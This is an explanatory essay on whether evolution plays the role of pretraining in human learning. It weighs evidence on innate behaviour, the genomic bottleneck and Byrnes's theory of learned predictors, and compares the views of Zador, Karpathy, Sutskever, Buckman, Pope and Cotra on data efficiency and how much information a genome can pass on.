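Mice also respond to looming shapes, which may help them escape from birds of prey. Zador cites Yilmaz and Meister (2013), who showed mice a dark disc on an overhead screen that grew as if something were approaching. The mice either ran for cover within about a second or froze. Laboratory mice have no experience of hawks and respond without training, so they evidently inherit a link between this cue and these actions. They already know how to run, so they need to inherit only that link.

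This case is consistent with Byrnes's view. He says that mice have a bird-detecting circuit in the brainstem that connects directly to a running-away circuit, also in the brainstem. He thinks an innate response is good design when an animal needs it from birth or when a single mistake could be fatal.

#### Place cells

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that become active when an animal is in a particular location, called the cell's place field. Langston and colleagues (2010), whom Zador cites, recorded from rat pups about two and a half weeks old as they explored an open space outside the nest for the first time. The pups already had place cells, although these became more reliable over the following weeks. New place fields form when a rat enters a new environment, so the maps they make up can't be innate.

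By the tests in the table, the pups inherited the tendency to form such maps, which probably involves both a wiring bias and a learning rule. Zador calls this tendency innate "scaffolding". Byrnes includes the hippocampus among the parts that learn from scratch, arguing that a memory system is useless until it holds some memories. The recordings fit both descriptions, but they don't show that the pups had a useful map of any place before visiting it.

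#### Faces

Faces are the most disputed case. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and Zador reports that monkeys raised without seeing faces preferred faces the first time they saw them. He also points to the fusiform face area, a part of the cortex that responds selectively to faces. People who lose it have permanent trouble recognising faces. He concludes that the circuitry for processing faces may be innate, while each individual learns particular faces.

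The brain damage shows that adults need this area, but not that the area is innate, because an area can become essential through learning. Literate adults have a nearby area that responds to written words, and writing is far too recent for that area to have evolved for reading.

The monkey evidence is also mixed. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised monkeys without exposure to faces and then scanned their brains. The monkeys had developed cortical areas for other categories, such as hands, but not for faces. They also didn't prefer to look at faces, which contradicts the earlier result. The missing face areas are evidence against an inherited cortical representation of faces, but monkeys may still inherit a wiring bias that determines where face areas form when they see faces.

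Byrnes, following Morton and Johnson (1991), attributes newborns' interest in faces to the brainstem. On this account, a crude innate detector directs the infant's attention towards faces, and the cortex learns about them because the infant sees so many. This fits the monkeys' missing face areas well, but their lack of any preference for faces is harder to explain, unless the detector fades without use.

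### Little information does not mean little knowledge

A limit on how much information the genome holds doesn't determine what that information is for, and the animal cases show that some of it is knowledge. A mouse that has never met a hawk runs from a shape overhead as if it knew that hawks are dangerous. So the fact that the genome holds little information doesn't imply that it holds learning rules.

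A rough calculation shows how much room the genome has for innate responses. Suppose a brain has 5,000 types of neuron, and the genome specifies for every ordered pair of types whether the first connects to the second. At one bit for each of the 25 million pairs, this takes 3.1 megabytes, less than half of Yudkowsky's 7.5. The genome also needs instructions for producing the types and guiding them to one another, so the total is higher. Still, a single innate response might use only a few of these connections.

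Even fairly long pieces of knowledge could fit in the genome. A list of 20,000 words at ten bytes each takes 200 kilobytes, so even Yudkowsky's estimate leaves room for an adult's vocabulary. Humans don't inherit one partly because selection is slow. At 1 bit per generation, which is in line with Worden's limit, the list would take 1.6 million generations to accumulate, or 32 million years at 20 years per generation, and languages change within centuries. A word is also useless until it is connected to a concept, and if people learn their concepts, the genome would need to encode a way to find them in the brain.

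### Concepts the genome can't locate

This last problem provides a better argument for the learning reading than the size of the genome does. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, set it out in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), using the fear of death as an example:

1. People learn the concept of death during their lives.
2. The neurons that come to represent it probably don't end up at a predictable place in the brain.
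3. A circuit that detects thoughts of death would have to connect to those neurons.
4. So the genome can't directly specify such a circuit, and the fear of death must arise in some other way.

Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, or someone of higher status. He compares the genome's position with that of engineers who want an AI system to value trees. They expect the system to learn what a tree is, but before training they can't write code that reads the concept out of the network, because they don't know where or how the network will represent it.

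The senses are an exception, because their signals arrive in predictable places. Nerve fibres from the retina have much the same position in everyone, so Turner accepts that the genome could build a simple detector for cute faces and connect it to a reward. Byrnes uses the same distinction to explain why mammals have two visual systems. The visual cortex may learn to recognise expanding dark shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will do so, and therefore can't connect them to an escape circuit. The superior colliculus, in the brainstem, has fixed circuitry that can do this job. On Byrnes's account both systems are necessary, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden has cited the duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design. Fruit flies have a similar arrangement for smell, with one pathway to a learning centre and another to a region for innate responses.

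Turner's argument depends only indirectly on the bottleneck. A genome that could list every connection in the brain could also fix the location of every concept. Ours can't, and neither could one ten times as large, so its exact size makes little difference. The argument also applies only to concepts that people learn, so it gives no reason to doubt that mice inherit their response to looming shapes.

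#### Could the genome find concepts anyway?

Turner considers whether concepts form in predictable places. Edge detectors form in the first visual area of the cortex, shape detectors form further along, and perhaps the concept of a person always forms at a certain position relative to both. He replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so a circuit that checked the usual position would miss their concept of a person, yet they care about others as much as sighted people do. This is good evidence against a single circuit that checks one visual location, but it doesn't exclude several circuits that use different senses.

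The genome might instead identify a learned concept by specifying a crude template and connecting a circuit to whichever neurons respond when something matches it. Imprinting in chicks seems to work roughly like this. According to a reader who replied to Turner, an innate circuit detects any large moving thing that stays nearby, which is nearly always a parent. The learned part of the brain then takes over, and the chick follows that particular individual. If a human or a glider is there at the right time, the chick imprints on that instead.

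Turner answered that imprinting relies on direct sensory cues, so the genome never has to locate a learned concept. That is right if "locating" a concept means specifying a connection to it in advance. But imprinting still reliably links an innate drive to a learned representation, and his critics care about that outcome.

Another critic argued that evolution had solved much of this problem before the cortex existed, because older circuits already regulated hunger, fear and the state of the body. The cortex receives signals from these circuits and learns to predict them, so its concepts connect to them automatically. Imagining a dangerous person with a weapon, for instance, can set off a bodily fear response. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the connection reaches abstract concepts.

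Turner at first put the chance that the genome accesses the concept of other people at under 4%. After talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he put the chance that it accesses several interesting mental events at about 8%, then lowered that to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of Lorenz. These are his subjective estimates, since nobody has measured how often the genome does this.

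Genes could influence a bias by changing how quickly someone learns or how strongly a reward affects them, without any circuit that recognises the relevant thoughts. So the objection that genes account for part of the variation in human biases and values doesn't refute Turner.

### Byrnes's answer: learned predictors of innate reactions

Byrnes accepts that learned concepts have no labels the genome can use. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he proposes that the brain finds the relevant ones by learning which of them predict innate reactions. His main example is the fear of spiders:

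1. **An innate detector responds.** A circuit in the brainstem reacts to small things that skitter, and the person flinches and feels a jolt of alarm.
2. **Attention shifts.** The same circuit turns the eyes towards the spider and makes the cortex process what they see.
3. **A predictor learns.** A group of neurons, probably in or near the amygdala, receives signals from the cortex and learns which patterns of activity go with the alarm.
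4. **The reaction generalises.** The cortex uses some of the same neurons when the person hears the word "spider", so the word now activates the predictor, which can set off the alarm without any spider.

The predictor does ordinary supervised learning, with the innate reaction as the right answer. The simplest rule of this kind, with an added factor for attention, is

Δwᵢ = ηa(s − o)xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of cortical neuron i, wᵢ is the strength of its connection to the predictor, and o is the predictor's output, the sum of wᵢxᵢ over all its inputs. The supervisor signal s is 1 when the innate alarm occurs and 0 when it doesn't. The factor a is 1 when the person is attending to what they see and 0 when they are imagining or remembering something.

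Suppose that η = 0.5 and one cortical neuron, which responds to the idea of a spider, starts with a weight of 0. After one spider the weight is 0.5, after two 0.75, and after three 0.875. The word "spider" then activates this neuron and produces an output of 0.875, close to the full alarm. The rule doesn't specify which neuron represents spiders, so the genome has to specify only the innate detector, the predictor and the connection between them.

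The shift of attention prevents false associations. Byrnes imagines someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. If the daydream continued, the predictor would connect the alarm to Taylor Swift. The orienting reflex replaces the daydream with the sight of the spider before the predictor updates, so the predictor strengthens its connections from neurons that represent the spider.

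Social feelings would work in a similar way but need more steps. Byrnes thinks that innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people activate a common signal, which he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species). A predictor learns this signal, so it also occurs when someone merely thinks of another person. The signal then briefly reduces attention to the thinker's own bodily state, so that any feeling the cortex produces at that moment can count as a guess about what the other person feels. Byrnes bases his accounts of compassion, spite and the wish for admiration on this mechanism.

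Marblestone believes Byrnes has answered the question of how evolution encodes high-level desires, though he calls the work very speculative. In his example, he feels embarrassed because he imagines the AI researcher Yann LeCun hearing him describe LeCun's theory badly. Evolution couldn't have encoded anything about LeCun or podcasts, but it could provide rough signs that someone is important or displeased, and a predictor could then learn that LeCun matches those signs.

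The mechanism is limited because a predictor learns only when the innate reaction occurs. People can't learn to fear death from repeated experience of dying, so Byrnes's account would have to explain that fear through reactions to things like pain, heights and loud noises, together with people's own reasoning about what they would lose by dying.

It also makes a prediction that animal experiments could test. If researchers silenced an innate detector before an animal had met the thing it detects, the animal should never learn to fear signs of that thing. If they silenced it after the animal had learned this fear, the fear should persist, at least at first.

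### How good is the evidence?

Byrnes describes the innate detectors and the predictors as "rock-solid" in his own mind. He is less sure of the role of attention, and he calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative and at best oversimplified. He also doesn't know exactly where some of the parts are. The visual detectors, for example, might be in an area next to the superior colliculus. The abstract of the latest version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still presents the theory as a sketch.

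There is some support for individual parts of Byrnes's theory. In the fruit fly's learning centre, dopamine signals train groups of neurons to predict food or harm from sensory information, and Marblestone thinks these groups resemble Byrnes's predictors. A reader of Turner's essay reports that researchers have moved away from the idea that people inherit a fear of snakes and spiders, and towards the idea that people inherit a tendency to notice the shapes of these animals, which makes the fear easier to learn. This tendency resembles the role Byrnes gives to attention, although his theory also includes an innate alarm to learn from.

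#### Does the cortex start out useless?

The behaviour of newborns is one of several kinds of indirect evidence for the larger claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. But he warns that such evidence is hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies stick out theirs. Early behaviour may also be learned, because a three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds and learning may begin in the womb.

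Another reason to favour learning machinery is that the cortex handles vision, language and planning with much the same tissue. One learning algorithm could do all three with different inputs, just as one design of artificial network can learn to produce text, images or music. Byrnes can't see how a uniform cortex could do so many jobs unless it learned them. However, inherited connections between areas, and gradients of gene activity across the cortex, could give similar tissue different starting points.

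Byrnes also relies heavily on an argument about randomness. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that seem to mix their inputs in many combinations. The human genome holds 6 billion bits, or one for every eight granule cells, so it can't specify each cell's inputs separately. Byrnes thinks chance settles the details, which would mean that the neurons receiving these signals can't use them without learning what they mean. In fruit flies, comparable cells do connect differently in genetically identical animals. The argument seems convincing for the cerebellum but is weaker for the cortex, where he says many areas, but not all, have cells of this kind. Spontaneous activity before birth might also train some connections without experience of the outside world.

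Even basic visual perception depends partly on experience. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look different because of the arrowheads at their ends. Segall and colleagues (1966) tested people in 16 societies. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari saw little or no illusion. Segall and colleagues suggested that growing up among the square corners of modern buildings trains people to see the illusion. If so, this is evidence that people learn some features of vision that once seemed fixed, though it doesn't show that the visual cortex begins with no useful content.

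#### Cell types

Catalogues of cell types provide the most direct connection to the genome. Fei Chen, Evan Macosko and others have sorted cells by which genes are active in them, especially in the mouse brain. Marblestone, who speaks loosely of thousands of types, says they found many more specialised ones in the regions that Byrnes assigns to the Steering Subsystem than in the cortex.

Patel asked why each reward function would need its own type of cell. Marblestone answered that neurons in an innate circuit must connect to the right partners without learning. They most likely do this by matching surface molecules, as in Sperry's theory, and cells that carry different molecules count as different types. A learning area can repeat a few cell types many times because changes at the synapses supply the details. He therefore expects much of the part of the genome that wires the brain to be devoted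 to the Steering Subsystem.

The difference in cell types fits this account, but it could have other causes. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control hormones, body temperature, breathing and sleep, so they may need cells with different chemistry whether or not those cells take part in reward. Having many cell types in one region also doesn't show how much the genome specifies in another. The cortex could inherit a lot of structure with only a few types, because a molecular gradient can guide many similar cells to different partners, as it does between the retina and the midbrain.

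The number of cell types is therefore better evidence that the hypothalamus and brainstem have a detailed set of inherited circuits than that the cortex has none. The catalogues also don't show how the cells connect or what most of them do, which is why Marblestone wants neuroscientists to map every connection in a mouse brain.

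## Should evolution count as pretraining?

People seem to learn from far less data than language models do. Patel says in *Andrej Karpathy* that Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A person who took in three words every waking second would reach about 950 million words by age 15, and real children take in far fewer. Even allowing for words that split into several tokens, Llama 3 trained on more than ten thousand times as much text as that hypothetical person.

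A common reply to comparisons of how much data humans and language models need is that the human total should include whatever evolution contributed, because a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a network starts from random weights. If that is right, language models may not be especially inefficient learners. Otherwise, children are evidence that there is a way to learn from far less data, and that it is compact enough to fit in a genome.

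The gap is hard to express as a single number because models also learn more from the extra data. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel asked Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, whether evolution or childhood corresponds to pretraining. Sutskever answered that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that the models make. Some of the 15 trillion tokens therefore contributed facts that no teenager learns.

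### Experience, computation and information

There are three ways to count what evolution contributed, and people who say that it "did the pretraining" often don't specify which they mean.

- *Experience* is the lives that natural selection drew on. Zador speaks of quadrillions of individuals.
- *Computation* is the number of operations that all those nervous systems performed. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, put it at about 10^41.
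- *Information* is what reaches a newborn through the genome, which is at most 6 × 10^9 bits.

The table compares these with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Its figures are based on 16 bits per weight and the standard rule that training takes about six operations per weight per token.

| | Evolution | Pretraining of Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | at least 10^15 lives | 15 trillion tokens |
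| Computation | about 10^41 operations | about 6 × 10^24 operations |
| Information passed on | at most 6 × 10^9 bits | at most 1.1 × 10^12 bits |

On these figures, evolution used more than 10^16 times as much computation, yet it could pass on less than a hundredth as much information.

The genomic bottleneck limits only how much information an animal can inherit. An animal may see, try and remember a great deal, but selection responds only to how many offspring it leaves, and what it learned dies with it. If a quadrillion lives shaped the human genome, the genome has room for about one bit per 170,000 of them. Zador writes that evolution encodes into the genome most of the data that contribute to an animal's fitness. More accurately, selection used those data, since the genome can't contain them.

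Pretraining also discards most of the information in its training data. Patel estimates that this Llama model can store about 0.07 bits per training token, and Karpathy calls the result a "hazy recollection" of the training documents. But the model's 140 gigabytes can still hold an enormous number of facts.

Evolution's computation deserves some credit, because a short result can take a huge amount of work to find. A random 128-bit password fits in 16 bytes, but guessing it takes about 1.7 × 10^38 tries on average. Someone who inherits the password is spared that search, though they get no record of the failed guesses. A genome may similarly spare a child a search. But 10^41 operations is a poor measure of how much searching it spares, because those operations were part of animals' daily lives and most had no effect on which genes survived.

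### The genome beside a trillion-parameter model

The difference in information grows with larger models. Mistral Large 4, reported in October 2026 to have 1.05 trillion parameters, would take up 2.1 terabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. That is 2,800 times the raw capacity of the human genome and 280,000 times Yudkowsky's 7.5-megabyte estimate for the brain's share.

These ratios compare storage, which can greatly exceed the knowledge it holds. Engineers can often remove most of a network's weights with little loss. A reader who replied to Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, similarly objected that models have so many parameters partly because dense layers, in which every input connects to every output, run efficiently on current hardware, and that the "real" model inside may be much smaller. But even if 99% of the trillion-parameter model were superfluous, the remaining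 21 gigabytes would still be 28 times the size of the genome.

A more serious problem is that a byte of code can specify much more of a network than a byte of weights. A weight is one number in a fixed calculation, whereas one line of code can set up a million connections. The genome is more like code, because development expands it into a brain. The program that builds and trains a network can be very short, so the genome looks small compared with a model's weights but large compared with the program that produced them. Choosing either comparison therefore assumes an answer to which part of building a model evolution corresponds to.

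The program can't produce the trained weights without the training data, which for Llama 3 would take around 32 terabytes uncompressed, at 17 bits per token. Similarly, a genome can't produce an adult's knowledge without experience.

The comparison shows that evolution can't have given newborns anything like the store of facts in a large model. It might have given them something like what Karpathy calls the "cognitive core", a model stripped of most of its knowledge but not its methods of thinking and solving problems. He guesses that a good one would need about a billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, they would take up 2 gigabytes, which is 2.7 times the size of the whole genome and about 270 times Yudkowsky's estimate.

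Karpathy gives no calculation for his estimate of a billion parameters, and Patel thought the cognitive core might be far smaller, because recent models with a hundredth as many parameters had matched older ones. Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes would hold 3.75 million parameters at two bytes each. Nobody has built a cognitive core that small, but the compression experiments showed that a genome wouldn't need to store each weight separately.

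### The case for the analogy

Zador uses the phrase "supervised evolution" to make the limited claim that training has to do the work of both evolution and learning within a lifetime. He also distinguishes inheritance from transfer learning, in which engineers start a new task with a network trained on an old one. Engineers usually copy all or most of the network's connections, while an animal inherits only what its genome can encode.

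When Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", he is comparing only the results of the two processes. In the same conversation, from October 2025, he warned against analogies with animals, because a very different process produced them. His example was a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of birth. He thinks this ability must be built in, although he has no idea how DNA encodes it. He describes language models as "ghosts" instead of animals because they come from imitating what people have written on the internet.

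Karpathy also sees the knowledge that models gain in pretraining as a side effect that engineers should try to reduce. He suspects that models rely on what they have memorised and do badly when a task goes beyond it, whereas people's poor memories force them to look for general patterns. His view is close to Patel's objection that evolution supplies a way of finding knowledge.

Buckman, an AI researcher, goes furthest. He matches gradient descent with evolution, and in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the text in front of it, with human learning. He lists several differences between people and neural networks that this removes:

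- Networks have separate training and inference phases, while human learning has no such division. On his view, evolution and life are the two human phases.
- Pretraining needs several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees. Evolution also needed enormous amounts of experience.
- Training a new skill into the weights takes many examples, while people need only a few. Models can also pick up a skill from a few examples when those appear in the prompt.
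- Training on a new skill can ruin an old one. Lineages lose old abilities too, and a reader of the essay regretted that we can no longer breathe under water.

Buckman adds a mathematical connection. Under certain assumptions, natural selection changes the average value of a trait in the direction that increases fitness, as gradient descent changes weights in the direction that reduces error. The standard formula for a single trait is

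Δz = G × β

Here Δz is the change in the trait's average per generation, G is the inherited part of the trait's variance, and β is the slope of the logarithm of fitness with respect to the trait. If G is 4 square centimetres and β is 0.1 per centimetre, the average rises by 0.4 centimetres. The formula applies to traits that genes influence, so it doesn't imply that evolution can adjust each synapse the way gradient descent adjusts each weight.

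Some evidence also suggests that pretraining can produce a learning procedure, as evolution did. Karpathy described a study in which a network received pairs of numbers that lay on a line and learned to predict the next one. The researchers found calculations in its weights that resembled gradient descent. He stressed that nobody knows how in-context learning works in general.

Buckman concedes that language models already have more parameters than human DNA has letters, and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a baby. Both weaknesses in the analogy reflect a mismatch in how much each learner inherits and how much it acquires. A person inherits at most 750 megabytes of genetic information and ends up with a brain whose connections would take hundreds of terabytes to list, although chance and development account for some of that. Llama 3 starts each conversation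 with 140 gigabytes of weights, and 100,000 tokens of context add only about 210 kilobytes of information.

Patel instead compares how much memory a model uses per token in context and in training. The model uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, 35 million times the 0.07 bits it stores per token of training. But it calculates those 320 kilobytes from the token, the preceding text and its weights, so they add no information. They make the context easy to use, which may well be why models seem most intelligent when they learn from context, but they don't bring the model's proportions any closer to a human's.

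### The case against

Byrnes gives nearly the opposite account in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay from the time of GPT-3. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) Here too he compares the genome with a code repository:

| Human | AI system |
|---|---|
| Genome | The repository of code for training and running the system |
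| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |

In this comparison, the engineers play the role of evolution. Byrnes's main reason is that automated search suits some design problems better than others. It works well for a program that takes little compute to run but is very complicated, such as an image classifier, because a computer can test it millions of times and no person could write it by hand. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles, so people are better placed to design them. He points out that people invented every well-known learning algorithm, just as they designed aircraft without an evolutionary search.

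Byrnes also thinks general intelligence requires a system to keep learning while it works. For example, a person who takes ten minutes to answer a difficult question can revise their ideas in the first five and use the new ones in the next five. He did not think GPT-3, whose weights stay fixed after training, could do this in the way that matters.

That judgement now needs a new argument. Patel's main example of apparent intelligence in newer models is that they detect a mistake, back up and try another approach, all within the context. This ability came from the automated search that trained the weights, so it somewhat supports Buckman's view. But people still wrote the training algorithm, which is what Byrnes's comparison is about.

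Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, reaches a similar view in a discussion of the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did. He describes evolution as an outer search over learning processes. Each animal starts afresh, learns for a lifetime and dies, after which selection makes one small change to the genome. The closest equivalent in AI is a search over architectures and training settings, in which each candidate needs its own training run.

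Pope estimates that one person, at two brain updates a second for 20 years, makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step that evolution takes. AI companies divide their resources differently, settling most choices with small experiments and using most of their computation for one large run. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation.

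Culture lets people keep part of what each generation learns. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of it survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. A child gets this information through experience, so it is part of the child's data and can't count as inherited pretraining. It may improve that data, because parents and teachers select and explain what they pass on. A language model learns from the same culture, but Karpathy says that a random document from a pretraining set is usually rubbish. So children may need less data than language models partly because their data is better, and neither evolution nor the learning algorithm would explain that part of the gap.

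The comparison with code fits much better than Buckman's, since the genome is small relative to the amount of detail an animal learns. Its weakness is that training code usually starts a network from random weights, while the response of mice to looming shapes showed that animals don't start that way. A genome can therefore do some of what pretraining does. Byrnes allows for this by including reflexes and reward functions in the repository.

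Marblestone offers a reason why evolution and pretraining would store different things. In *Adam Marblestone*, he and Patel discuss "amortising", which means doing a calculation in advance and storing the result for reuse. Patel suggests that this is more useful for digital minds, because engineers can copy the stored results. Marblestone adds that evolution has to pass everything through the genome, and that human surroundings change quickly. He thinks evolution therefore put little into the starting state of the cortex and more into innate behaviours and rewards. On this account, pretraining stores knowledge because weights are easy to copy, whereas evolution could not copy what a brain had learned.

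### Seeing, moving and doing mathematics

Sutskever separates skills by how long our ancestors needed them. They had to see, hear and move for hundreds of millions of years, so he finds it plausible that evolution gave us a very strong prior for these skills. Robots can become dexterous after vast amounts of simulated practice, but to him they still seemed far from learning a new movement in the real world as quickly as a person does. He also recalls that at five his ability to recognise cars was already good enough for driving, although a small child spends most of the time at home and sees little variety.

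Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they bring to the lessons whatever vision they inherited and some sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. This makes the familiar example less impressive, because the ten hours cover only the last step.

Sutskever thinks an evolved prior probably doesn't explain how people learn language, mathematics and programming, and he is most confident about the last two. They are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. If people still learn them quickly and reliably, that suggests to him that people "might have just better machine learning, period". Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who made much the same distinction in 1988. Moravec thought that our senses and movements drew on a billion years of experience, and that abstract thought was a new trick, perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

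The argument is good evidence against an inherited prior for mathematics, but weaker evidence against inheritance in general. Sutskever's alternative, a better learning algorithm that helps with everything, would also have to be inherited through the genome. Mathematics may also draw on older abilities, such as judging quantities and imagining movement in space. And people invented its notation and teaching methods for human learners, discarding what students could not follow. A fair test would use a subject that is new to both the person and the machine, and that nobody has adapted to human minds.

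Sutskever says that pretraining has no human counterpart. He sees some resemblance to both evolution and childhood, and thinks pretraining is meant to do what both do. Evolution may still have an advantage because it gives people emotions. Sutskever recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever takes this as a hint that emotions, which are fairly simple and largely inherited, help people judge how well they are doing before they know the final result. He isn't sure whether pretraining can provide the same thing.

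| | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of a human lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Buckman | Pretraining | In-context learning |
| Zador | Part of what training does | The rest of what training does |
| Karpathy, speaking to Patel | Pretraining, judged by its result | No single counterpart |
| Sutskever, speaking to Patel | Pretraining, only in part | Pretraining, only in part |
| Pope | A search over architectures and training settings | One training run |
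| Byrnes | The engineers who write the code | Training |

### What a few well-chosen bits can save

The strongest defence of evolution's contribution is that the genome's limited capacity for information doesn't matter much. Sutskever says evolution gave us "a small amount of the most useful information possible". For example, the convolution rule described earlier is a short instruction, but it greatly reduces what a learner has to learn.

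For one imaginary learner, however, the size of a prior does limit how much it can save. Suppose that b bits are enough to specify the useful part of the genome, so there are 2^b possible versions. Each version g, together with the brain that grows from it, assigns a probability P_g(x) to everything the learner will experience, x. Now imagine a learner M that doesn't know which version is best but has unlimited computing power. It runs all of them and averages their probabilities:

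M(x) = 2^(−b) × Σ P_g(x) ≥ 2^(−b) × P_best(x)

The inequality holds because the best version is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P_best(x) + b

Surprise, in bits, is −log₂ of a probability. So over its whole life, M's total surprise is at most b bits greater than that of a learner born with the best genome.

With Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes, b is 60 million. If M did one bit worse on every word, it could do so for at most 60 million words, which is 1/250,000 of Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens. If it did a hundredth of a bit worse per word, the disadvantage could last for up to 6 billion words. Either way, the information in a genome this small can't by itself explain why a machine would need trillions of extra words to predict language as well as a child.

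No such learner could exist, because it would have to run 2^60,000,000 brains. A real machine has to search for good solutions with limited computation, and a good prior saves it from much of that search. So how much data evolution saves us, compared with a particular machine, depends partly on how badly that machine searches. (The result also covers only prediction. An animal that must choose its actions can pay for ignorance in other ways, for example by being eaten.)

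Putting a price on the saving would take an experiment with two learners that differ only in their inherited prior. Both would learn from the same supply of new examples until they reached the same accuracy. If the learner without the prior needed m₀ examples, and the one with a prior of b bits needed m₁, the saving per bit would be

(m₀ − m₁) / b

For example, a hypothetical one-megabyte prior that cut the number of examples needed from 10 million to 1 million would save about 1.1 examples per bit. Repeating the test with priors of several sizes would show how the value changes as the bottleneck tightens. The tasks should include some that resemble those of the outer loop and some that don't. Under Sutskever's distinction, a specific prior should save many examples only on the similar tasks, while a better way of learning should save many on both kinds.

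The nearest existing result is from Shuvaev and colleagues, who tested transfer to photographs of house numbers using a genome of about 60 kilobytes. But they counted passes through the data, and each pass repeats the same pictures, so they measured how much computation was saved, not how many different pictures the network needed.

Researchers can't run the comparison on people because they can't remove a child's inherited prior. They might be able to use newly hatched chicks instead, since they can control and record nearly everything a chick sees. They could then train an artificial network on the recording, and any remaining difference between the chick and the network would have to come from the chick's inheritance, its ability to act, or its way of learning.

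### Cotra's two anchors

In a 2020 report, Cotra used these comparisons to forecast when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one with at least as great an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She weighted several biology-based estimates of the computation required, which she called anchors, and two of them relied on evolution.

The *evolution anchor* sets the required computation at the total performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. This produced the 10^41 operations mentioned above, and she gave the anchor a weight of 10%. Critics pointed out that it counts only neurons. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' bodies and environment, which could take many times more computation.

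The *genome anchor*, also weighted at 10%, assumes that the model needs as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, and uses as much computation per second as a human brain. It also assumes that the number of parameters determines how much training the model needs, and that feedback is slow, as it is in evolution. Her median was about 10^33 operations, a hundred-millionth of the evolution anchor, because gradient descent should search much more efficiently than natural selection.

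The main objection to the genome anchor is that it treats bytes of the genome as if they were parameters of a trained model. That would make sense if people learned nothing during their lives, because then the genome would encode everything an adult can do. Critics argued that because people do learn, synapses are the better match for parameters, and the genome corresponds to the architecture, the learning rule and their settings. One critic guessed that engineers would need 10 to 100 lifetime-length training runs to find good settings, which is only 10 to 100 times the computation of Cotra's *lifetime anchor*, an estimate based on one person growing up, with a median of about 10^28 operations. The critic admitted that the guess had no particular basis.

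One can still defend the genome anchor by imagining a network whose inherited parameters control a much larger set of quantities that change during life. Critics replied that commonly used recurrent networks have more weights than changing activations. The maze learners of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, do have many more changing quantities than inherited parameters, but they are tiny, and no leading AI system works that way.

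Cotra gave 65% of the weight to anchors based on brain-sized neural networks, so the argument over the genome affected only part of her forecast. Her median date was about 2050. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) credits her report with foreseeing the importance of scale and the current boom, but says a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". That criticism applies to the forecast as a whole, so it doesn't settle which biological comparison was right.

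### Human efficiency and machines that keep learning

If Buckman is right, we should compare a child's learning with a model's learning within its context window, and compare pretraining with the whole history of our ancestors. People would have no clear advantage in data efficiency, because evolution used far more experience than any model's pretraining. A machine that kept learning on the job would do so mainly in its context. Its weights would stay fixed, like a genome, and engineers would try to give it a longer context and some way to preserve what it learned. The shared scratchpad Karpathy suggests, which models would edit and read for their own purposes, would be the equivalent of culture. But a context holds little information. A job can take a person years to learn, and it is unclear how much of that learning notes can replace.

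If Byrnes and Pope are right, childhood is the training run and people really do need far less data. The recipe for learning that way, including its rewards and reflexes, would take at most megabytes, so engineers could hope to find a comparable one without repeating evolution. Their machines would keep changing their weights after release. Ordinary networks handle this badly because training on one skill can damage another, so the new learning rule would have to prevent that damage as well as learn from less data.

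Sutskever's division by skill implies that evolution counts as pretraining for some skills more than others, which fits the evidence on innate behaviour better than a simple yes or no. For vision and movement, some of our efficiency probably comes from our ancestors, and a machine would need large amounts of data, simulation or built-in assumptions to match it. For mathematics and programming, most of the advantage would lie in how people learn, and more pretraining would be an inefficient substitute.

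He expects a successful system to resemble a very able 15-year-old, who knows little at first and has to learn each job by doing it. Patel pointed out that copies of the system could learn different jobs at the same time and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do because they can't merge their brains.
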